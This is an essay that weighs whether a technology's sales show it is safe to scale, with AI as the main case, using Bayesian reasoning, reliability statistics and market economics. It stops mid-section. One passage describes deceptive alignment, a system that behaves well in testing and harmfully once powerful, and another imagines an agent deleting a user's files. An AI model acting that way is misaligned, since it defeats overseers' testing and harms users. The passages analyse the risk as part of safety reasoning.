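# Commercial success as evidence that a technology is safe to scale

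## The inference from sales to safety

People often treat a technology's commercial success as evidence that it is safe. They reason that if millions of customers keep paying for it, it must work, somebody must have it under control, and making more of it or building a bigger version can do little harm. Engineers, investors and lawmakers all sometimes reason this way, and they are often right. They have also been badly wrong, as with leaded petrol, which motorists bought for decades because it made engines run better, while the exhaust poisoned people who had no part in the purchase. Whether the inference holds has become a pressing question for artificial intelligence, because AI companies use the success of one generation of systems to justify and finance a larger one.

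### The argument at its strongest

People who use a product every day test it in conditions that a laboratory would not have anticipated. If it fails, the buyer bears the loss, stops paying and tells other people, and rival sellers spread the news. Sellers know this, so they spend money on preventing failures before customers find them. They also have reason to make products controllable, since a machine that doesn't respond to its operator isn't doing the job the operator paid for. A product that has kept millions of customers for years has therefore passed a very large number of tests by people with their own money at stake. The argument also doesn't depend on customers alone. In her talk *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems*, the philosopher Amanda Askell lists liability law and regulation alongside market incentives as the standard reasons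 for firms to make safe products. A firm that sells dangerous goods may face a lawsuit or an inspection before its customers notice a problem.

Applying the argument to AI requires defining a few terms. A large language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps instead of only answering questions. For example, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said in a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sixth Street that Claude can go onto a user's computer and open, move or delete files. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A misaligned agent might delete files its user wanted to keep, even though nobody meant harm.

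*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies a careful version of this argument to AI. They predict that people will stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". In their account, organisations try a system on unimportant jobs first and give it more important decisions only after it has done well. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and people would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with a serious decision. They also note that alignment training was instrumental in bringing language models to market, which suggests that at least some kinds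 of misbehaviour reduce sales.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. By their account, Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety outcomes. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes, fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and success is causal, and for Cruise and Uber that seems right. But four companies make a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, was still facing lawsuits and regulators when they wrote. Cruise's setback also depended on a regulator, since passengers cannot revoke a licence. The cases support only the narrower claim that unsafe firms lose out where crashes are public and somebody has the power to act on them.

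Corporate buyers of AI seem to care about safety. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits the company's safety-first positioning with reassuring them that its models are less risky than competitors'. Buyers can see this positioning, though, and a reputation for safety can help sell a product whether or not they can check that it is deserved.

### Success, safety and scaling

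One problem with the inference is that its main terms each cover several things. Adoption is the number of people or firms that use a product. Revenue is what they pay for it, and a handful of large customers can supply most of it. Market value reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it can be very high before anyone has used the product much. Exposure is the amount of real use, in miles, flights, patient-years or hours of work. Exposure gives faults a chance to appear, and the other measures can be poor guides to it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that the total came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

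Exposure also has to be measured in a unit that doesn't inflate it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected to a definition that counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. In most hazardous work, one can imagine a catastrophe at every second of the day, so almost any organisation would qualify. They suggested comparing accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation.

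A product can be useful to its buyers and reliable without being safe. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. NIST treats safety separately, as a matter of not endangering life, health, property or the environment. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly 40 years, illustrated the difference in a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM. A chemical plant, she wrote, may produce its chemicals very reliably while polluting the land around it. The plant's customers get what they ordered, so its sales don't reflect the harm to its neighbours.

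ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to whoever is in charge, and to accept and carry out that controller's instructions. Ordinary use may hardly test this. Somebody can work with an agent for a year without needing to stop it halfway through a task, and will then know little about whether it would have stopped. A sale is good evidence that the buyer finds a technology useful and fair evidence that it is reliable in the buyer's own circumstances, but poor evidence of anything the buyer neither experiences nor tries.

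Scaling can mean making more copies, building more powerful versions, or extending a technology to new uses. Making more copies multiplies the harm from any existing fault, and identical copies may all fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could misbehave and cause catastrophic data loss.

In AI, scaling usually means building more powerful versions. Dario Amodei helped discover scaling laws, which TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024) describes as the finding that training with more data and computing power improves performance without new algorithms. According to TIME, he grew concerned that those factors, together with market incentives, could undermine safety. Better performance doesn't show how a larger model will behave when its operator wants to stop it.

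A product with a good safety record can be unsafe in a new use, even if the product itself hasn't changed. Leveson wrote in Communications of the ACM that the inertial reference software was perfectly safe in the European rocket Ariane 4. Reusing it in Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

### How far a success should move a belief

Probability theory gives the strength of the inference exactly, provided that somebody can supply two numbers: how often a safe technology would succeed, and how often a faulty one would. The rule is Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of one to one and 75% is three to one. Then:

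odds of safety after the success = odds before × (probability of success if safe ÷ probability of success if faulty)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Evidence supports a claim only when the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false (*Bayes’ Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), which here means a ratio above one. Doctors use the same ratio to judge a diagnostic test, dividing the share of sick patients who test positive by the share of healthy patients who do. If commercial success is a test for safety, the faulty technologies that sell are its false positives, and the test's value depends heavily on how common they are.

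The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an observer thinks a new technology is as likely to be safe as faulty, and that a safe technology has a 0.30 probability of commercial success, since many sound products fail because of price or bad timing.

Suppose first that the fault would be obvious, like brakes that fail within a month. Such a fault would usually ruin sales, so a faulty technology succeeds with probability 0.03, compared with 0.30 for a safe one. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.03, or 10. Commercial success therefore raises the odds of safety from 1:1 to 10:1, and the probability from 50% to 91%.

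If the fault is hidden, for example because it causes an illness that takes twenty years to develop, customers cannot react to it. The faulty technology then succeeds with probability 0.27, almost as often as the safe one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.11, so belief that the technology is safe rises only to 53%, even though the sales figures could be identical to those in the brakes example.

Commercial success can even be evidence against safety. If precautions require money or time, a firm that skips them can charge less or reach the market sooner, so the faulty technology may succeed more often than the safe one. If the faulty technology's chance of success is 0.40 instead of 0.27, the ratio is 0.75 and belief in safety falls to 43%. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a bakery that can offer lower prices because it spends nothing on keeping quiet. No single purchase makes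 a noticeable difference to the noise, so people who would all prefer a quieter market still buy the cheaper bread.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much for AI, but they also list races to the bottom on safety in steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation. They attribute these races to firms' ability to push the costs of poor safety onto others and to consumers' difficulty in judging safety. They write that the race goes away once regulation makes firms bear those costs. In terms of the likelihood ratio, such rules make a faulty technology less likely to succeed, so success becomes better evidence of safety than it was before.

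A high likelihood ratio does not guarantee a high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that an initially implausible hypothesis needs exceptionally strong evidence. The encyclopedia also gives the example of an American picked at random from all those alive on 1 January 2000. Learning that this person was 75 or older multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten, but raises the probability only from 0.9% to 8.2%, because death was so unlikely to begin with. Similarly, an observer who gave a technology a 10% chance of being safe, and then saw it succeed where a fault would have been obvious, should raise that estimate to 53%, not to the 91% that would be right for someone who started at 50%. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly a success supports safety and still disagree about whether the technology is safe, because they started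 with different estimates.

The calculation also has to be made for a specific fault. Years of brisk sales may justify great confidence that a drug does not make people sick within the hour, while barely changing the probability that it causes cancer twenty years later. Repeated success may not help much with the cancer question either. Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten independent successes, each with a ratio of 1.11, would take an observer from 50% to about 74%. But if all ten years passed without trouble because the disease takes twenty years to appear, the tenth year adds almost no evidence to the first.

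### Four questions for the evidence

Although nobody can look up the success rate of faulty technologies, people can find out whether a particular fault would have reduced sales, left them unchanged or increased them, and whether the answer still applies after scaling. This depends on whether the harm reaches the buyer, whether it shows quickly, whether anyone can trace it to the product, and whether the next version resembles the last.

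Buyers respond to harm that falls on them, but they respond to harm that falls on other people only if the law or their own conscience makes them take it into account. The buyer and the victim can be different people even within one institution. A hospital chooses the software it uses to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but a patient suffers when the software misses a case. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Epic's sepsis tool had seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis, so during testing the tool used information it would not have in time on a real ward.

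A fault that appears within a week reduces the next week's sales, but one that takes twenty years to appear does not affect sales until the product is everywhere. By then, people deciding whether to build a larger version will have seen only good sales figures. AI could also present a different problem, which researchers call deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well during testing and early use, then harmfully once it has acquired enough power. Such a system would pass every stage of the gradual handover that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect developers to catch it by examining the system's internals and using other AI tools. They may well be right, but sales would then add little to the evidence of safety that those checks provide.

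Tracing harm to its source is much easier in some industries than others. When a car or an aircraft crashes, investigators can usually connect the accident to a product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where critics blame recommendation algorithms for many ills, researchers still dispute the evidence, and market forces were arguably too weak to align revenue with public benefit. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. If so, the same revenue would be much better evidence of safety for one AI product than for another.

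A product's good record is evidence about other versions and uses only to the extent that they resemble the ones that produced it. When a company makes more copies of an unchanged product for the same kind of customer, most of the evidence still applies, except on the risk of many copies failing together. When the model is more powerful or the use is new, someone has to show that whatever made the old version safe is still there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), cautions that leading AI systems may do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model's long record of drafting letters without trouble is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a company's payments, even if the model hasn't changed.

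## How much use without failure can prove

A record without failures supports only a limited conclusion about a product's failure rate, even when the product never changes and customers never find new uses for it. How strong that conclusion can be depends on how much the product has been used, not on its revenue.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a product has the same probability p of ending in a particular kind of failure, and the uses are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of failure in the others. Then the probability that one use avoids this failure is 1 − p, and the probability that n uses all avoid it is (1 − p)^n.

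Nobody knows p, but a clean record makes high values hard to believe. If one use in a hundred failed, a run of 1,000 clean uses would happen only about once in 23,000 attempts. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value they keep is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent uses without a failure, a result known as the rule of three.

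An AI company that has seen a million sessions without a serious failure can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three in a million. At a billion sessions a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but nobody can tell that from the record. Whether the company should worry depends on whether the failures are clumsy letters or emptied bank accounts.

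Large scale also produces evidence quickly. At a billion sessions a day, three days without a failure would lower the bound to one failure a day. This is the best statistical argument for trusting very widely used products, since no laboratory could run three billion trials. But the company gets this evidence only by exposing its customers to whatever the failure rate turns out to be.

### The next stretch of use

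People deciding whether to expand a technology's use may care less about its failure rate than about whether the next stretch of use will go well. To calculate the probability that it will, they need a prior, meaning how likely they thought each possible failure rate was before they saw the record. Someone with no other information might use a uniform prior, which treats every value of q, the probability of a use without failure, as equally likely.

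For a given q, the probability of n clean uses is q^n. Averaging q^n over all values from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n + 1). By the same step, the probability of n + m clean uses is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next m uses are clean, given that the first n were:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

This is very reassuring about a single further use. After 1,000 clean uses, the next one will be clean with probability 1,001/1,002. But the probability that the next 1,000 will all be clean is only about one half, and for the next 10,000 it is about 9%. The company with a million clean sessions has about a 0.1% chance of getting through its first day of a billion sessions without a failure.

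So the formula's estimate depends on how much use lies ahead compared with how much has already happened. If a product's use grows tenfold every year, each new year will contain about nine times as much use as all previous years combined. At the start of each year, the formula therefore gives the product about a 10% chance of getting through the year without failure, however many such years it has already had.

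### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far lower than any test could confirm. Critical systems in civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites an estimate that helps explain why the requirement is so strict: even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

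They derived a version of the formula above for machines that run continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, an observer with no other information should give another t hours without a failure a probability of t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). To give a billion failure-free hours an even chance, the observer must first see a billion, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can make up for a shorter test, but then the conclusion depends almost entirely on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours must essentially believe it before the test begins.

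Littlewood and Strigini also considered developers who argue that their methods have always worked. With a uniform prior on the success rate, a developer whose n previous products all succeeded has a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of succeeding with the next one. After five successful products, the sixth has about a 14% chance of falling short. They thought even this was probably optimistic, because successive products are seldom similar enough to count as repetitions of one trial.

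The same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers would wait, on average, about 1.14 million years to see one copy fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

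Fixing bugs during the test helps less as the test goes on, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen steeply as programmers removed its first six bugs. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

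Regulators have approved such systems anyway. The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital electronics to fly. *Design for Validation* reports that the authority's head of avionics admitted it could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Strigini preferred designs that don't require software to be so reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines, which never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

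In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate and stood by their main conclusion, but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts then shifted to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program judging the results could recognise a failure.

Some products are extremely reliable, and people discover this through years of operating very many copies, which commercial success can provide and testing usually cannot. Even such a long record can end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

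### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars should be easier to assess than airliners, because the benchmark is human drivers, who crash fairly often. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to cover without a single death. This figure and those below use 95% confidence.

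| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

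A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Smaller improvements take longer to confirm. If the cars reduced deaths by 5% instead of 20%, they would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it. Safer cars are also harder to assess because they have fewer failures to count.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on a bell-shaped distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived without that distribution. They used it for their larger figures on deaths, which cover enough miles that they expected dozens of deaths.

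Another objection came from a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, who accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Paying customers can provide mileage on that scale, as passengers in driverless taxis have begun to do. But this evidence arrives only after the cars are on the road, too late to help decide whether to put them there.

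One reason to accept that order of events is that cars allowed on the road early might match the average human driver sooner and so save more lives overall, as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out. The paper also warns that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry altogether.

### Adding what engineers know

These calculations use little or nothing besides the product's record, but engineers usually know more than that. They may know that the design is simple, has generous safety margins, or differs only slightly from one with a long history. The uniform prior includes none of this knowledge. Under that prior, a product that fails half the time is as plausible as one that almost never fails, which no engineer would believe of a product that had passed a serious inspection.

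Ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can supply those honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the partial beliefs that assessors can defend, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. The method then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among all those that fit these beliefs.

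An illustrative case shows how much this can change. Suppose that inspection and analysis justify 90% confidence that a product cannot fail in a certain way at all, and that nobody can say anything about the other 10%. Let y be the probability that the fault, if it exists, would have stayed hidden throughout the record so far. If the next stretch of use is k times as long, the probability that it will be clean is

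(0.9 + 0.1 × y^(k + 1)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × y)

The pessimistic assessor picks the value of y that makes this as low as possible. That value represents a moderately common fault, because a very common one would already have appeared and a very rare one would probably stay hidden for longer. For a stretch as long as the record, the worst value of y is about 0.49 and the answer is 97%. For a stretch ten times as long, they are about 0.78 and 93%, compared with an answer of 9% under the uniform prior.

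This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rare failures make confidence impossible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of this general kind for future operation without failure. But in the example, most of the 93% comes from the inspection, since the assessor would have been at 90% with no record at all. An assessor who could justify only 50% confidence beforehand would reach about 60% after the same record.

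The method therefore needs independent grounds for believing that the fault is absent, and these can be hard to find. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still could not agree on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's dependability. Sales figures can't provide those grounds, because they mostly measure how much people have used the product, and adding them to the operating record counts the same evidence twice.

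*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if assessors suspect test results are not independent, and do not start with enough confidence in the system, favourable results will eventually make them less confident that it is reliable enough. In some scenarios, they would be more confident after a few failures than after none. A very long run without failure may suggest that the tests keep repeating the same easy case, whereas an occasional failure suggests that they are exploring different ones.

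### What breaks the calculation

The formulas all rely on a count of failures, so they give wrong results when failures go unreported. If people report only a fraction r of failures, the probability of an apparently clean record is (1 − rp)^n, and the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). If one user in ten reports a serious failure, a million apparently clean sessions are consistent with as many as 30,000 failures a day at a billion sessions a day. For a hidden fault, r may be close to zero, and no practical amount of use will then give a useful bound. Even car crashes are underreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but 382 when they include an estimate of unreported ones.

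A record without failures may not hold when conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. If an AI product handles a billion new sessions a day and 1% of them involve a task that nobody gave it before, the old record has no data on the tasks in ten million of those sessions.

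Use of an old version without failure may not show that a new version is reliable, even when the new version only fixes a fault. Most of the models that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed assumed that repairs succeed, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much damage that fault might do. They concluded that the only apparent way to be confident in a repair was to run the repaired software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to make them worse as better. A company that replaces its AI models every few months may never run one version long enough to show that its failure rate is low.

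The assumption of independence is perhaps the easiest to overlook. A common-cause failure occurs when one fault makes many copies fail together. In July 2024, for example, a single faulty update to CrowdStrike's software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). For the risk of a bad update, the relevant trials were the updates, not each computer's years of running smoothly. If a company has sent out 1,000 updates without an outage, the rule of three puts the upper bound at three outages per 1,000 updates, whether it has ten customers or ten million. At one update a day, that is consistent with about one outage a year.

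Engineers often try to guard against shared faults by having separate teams write different versions of a program and using the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe a well-known experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some problems are harder than others, and different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

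Testing may not reveal the dependence between versions' failures either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed the failures were independent, their estimate of the risk would be hundreds of times too low. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

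### Steady income from a rare risk

A business's record can also look excellent because it makes its money by taking a risk that seldom materialises. The financial economist Andrew Lo illustrated this in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001) with an imaginary hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners. He applied a simple trading rule to real market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund would have multiplied its investors' money by about 27, compared with less than four for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It would have gained an average of 3.7% a month and lost money in only 6 of the 96 months, compared with 36 for the index.

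The rule was to sell put options on the index. A put option pays its owner if the index falls below a set level, so selling one is like selling insurance against a crash. Lo's fund sold options that would pay out only if the index fell by more than about 7% within three months at most. Usually it didn't fall that far, and the fund kept what the buyers had paid. This took almost no skill, and a severe enough crash could have wiped the fund out.

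The record did contain a warning in August and September 1998, around the time of Russia's debt default, when the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, almost a third of its value. But it gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%. An investor could easily have taken the episode as proof that the fund could survive a crisis. Lo adds that such strategies tend to have a rather low standard deviation, a common measure of risk, which can lead institutions to put unusually large sums into them.

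Suppose a simpler, invented fund earns 1% in a normal month and has a 1% chance each month of losing everything. On average, its investors gain nothing. Yet the probability of eight years without a loss is 0.99^96, or 38%. If 100 managers ran independent funds like this, about 38 would have 96 profitable months in a row. Lo points out that few hedge-fund databases keep the histories of funds that have closed, so an investor might see only those 38. An investor who applied the rule of three would see that 96 months without a loss are consistent with a monthly risk of ruin as high as 3%.

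Real funds have failed after long success too. *Option Strategies* reproduces a letter in which the fund manager Victor Niederhoffer told his investors that their money appeared to be gone. "We took risks," he wrote. "We were successful for a long time." More recently, the fund Dynamic Alpha, which traded options on the S&P 500, failed after returning a consistent 16% a year from its launch in 2016. Institutional Investor's *When a Remarkably Consistent Fund Fails* reports that it had ranked 21st in a 2022 survey. Selling this kind of insurance can still be a good business. *Option Strategies* also cites research that found sellers earned unusually high returns for the risk they took. But a customer looking only at the monthly gains cannot tell how much of the income comes from skill and how much is payment for losses that haven't happened yet.

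An ordinary company can be in the same position without selling any options. Suppose it saves $10 million a year by leaving out a precaution, which creates a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion disaster. The expected cost is $20 million a year, twice the saving, but the company has a 90% chance of going ten years with higher profits and no disaster. A catastrophe insurer would hold capital against the claim because it knows what it has promised to pay, whereas the company may regard the saving as profit and spend it on expansion.

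## What buyers, investors and insurers reveal about safety

Customers can't punish a company for leaving out a precaution if they can't tell that it is missing. Economists classify products by how much customers can know about them.

### What a buyer can judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a coat, by inspecting it before they buy it, but they can judge an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, only after trying it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. One of its examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so patients' satisfaction is no evidence that they needed surgery. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer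 Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) observed that customers may still doubt a doctor or a mechanic after the work is done and paid for.

One product can have qualities of all these kinds. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a later paper by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, classes petrol as an ordinary good, whose characteristics everybody knows. That is true of how petrol runs an engine, but motorists could not have learned from driving what the lead in their exhaust was doing to other people.

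Buyers can also judge some qualities of AI products more easily than others. They can see at once whether a letter written by a model reads well, and they soon learn whether its code runs. But ordinary use doesn't reveal a security hole in the code that nobody has exploited yet. Revenue is therefore much better evidence that the code runs than that it is secure.

Hidden quality can also drive good products off the market. George Akerlof showed how in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. In his example, put into dollars, used cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they must all sell at one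 price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. The same thing happens at any other price p, because the average car on offer is worth only ¾p to a buyer, so nobody trades.

Careful testing can disappear in the same way if buyers can't see it, since it raises a firm's costs but not its price. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can counter this problem. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) explained why a brand name might work: a trusted firm can charge more than its costs year after year, and it will lose that income if customers catch it cheating. Whether this deters cheating depends on how quickly customers would notice. Suppose a firm earns an extra $1 a year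 from each customer who trusts it, and could save $5 a year per customer by secretly lowering quality. At 10% interest, if customers notice after one year, cheating gains the firm $4.55 in present value and costs it $9.09 in lost future income. If they take twenty years to notice, cheating gains it about $43 and costs it $1.49.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested several remedies by having 936 people play buyers and sellers in a market for a credence good. Making sellers liable for inadequate service helped a lot, while letting them build reputations helped little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. The experiment shows that sales can rise without customers getting better service, though a laboratory game for small sums can't show how large these effects are in a real industry.

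### Costs that fall on other people

Even fully informed customers may buy a product that harms people outside the transaction, a cost economists call an externality. Courts can make a firm pay for such harm, but only up to what the firm owns. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that injurers may take too little care when the damage would exceed their assets.

For example, suppose a firm has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster and could halve that chance by spending $20 million. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is well worth the cost. But if the firm has only $1 billion in assets, that is the most it can lose, and the precaution reduces its own expected losses by $5 million. The firm would need at least $4 billion in assets before the spending made sense for its owners.

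Shavell's argument also applies to large firms, because what matters is the firm's size relative to the harm. A company worth a trillion dollars couldn't pay for ten trillion dollars of damage caused by its product. Its shareholders have limited liability, so if the company went bankrupt, they would lose their investment but wouldn't owe the rest of the damages.

Firms can also shift losses onto their customers by contract. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms, although they protect customers against some copyright claims. If a business pays $1 million a year for a model and a failure costs it $50 million, it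 will usually bear $49 million itself.

This makes the customer's decision better evidence in one respect, since a business that will bear the loss has good reason to check the product first. But CSIS also reports that large customers routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers. These customers have only a handful of developers to choose from, and the practical alternative is to do without the most capable models, so a purchase may show only that the buyer had no better option.

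### How early luck can decide the winner

Buyers may have few alternatives because one technology got ahead early. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how this could happen. In his model, two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, because its makers gain experience and other firms make compatible products.

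Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer gets ten extra points of value from the one they naturally prefer, and each earlier sale of a technology adds one point to its value. While sales are close, people buy the one they prefer. Once A is 11 sales ahead, even those who prefer B do better by buying A, so everyone buys A from then on. The gap in sales changes at random until it reaches 11 in either direction, which takes 121 purchases on average. If the first three buyers all happen to prefer A, its chance of capturing the whole market rises from 50% to 64%.

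If one of the technologies has a fault that buyers can't see, it still wins half the time. The likelihood ratio is one, so winning is no evidence about whether a technology has such a fault, even if it later dominates the market completely.

Arthur also gave an example in which the better technology is certain to lose. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first buyer and gains one point for every ten sales. Technology B is worth only 4 points at first but gains three for every ten sales, so it would overtake A after 30 sales. Every buyer sensibly chooses A, so B never reaches 30 sales. A safer technology that becomes competitive only after people gain experience with it could lose the same way. Arthur thought light-water nuclear reactors might owe their dominance to an early lead.

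Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who disputed the popular story that the QWERTY keyboard beat a superior rival, think inferior technologies rarely beat better ones. They argue that if a technology would be better in the long run, its owner can sell it cheaply at first and make the money back later. This argument is strong when buyers will eventually pay for whatever makes the technology better, but weaker when its advantage is that it protects bystanders, because the owner may never be able to charge them for that protection.

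### How share prices respond to accidents

Share prices can react to a safety problem long before it affects annual revenue. Economists measure the reaction with an event study, which compares a share's return around some piece of news with the return they would have expected on those days. They usually calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where α is the share's usual return when the market is flat and β is how strongly it moves with the market. They estimate both from earlier trading. If α is zero, β is 1, the market falls by 1% and the share falls by 6%, the abnormal return is −5%.

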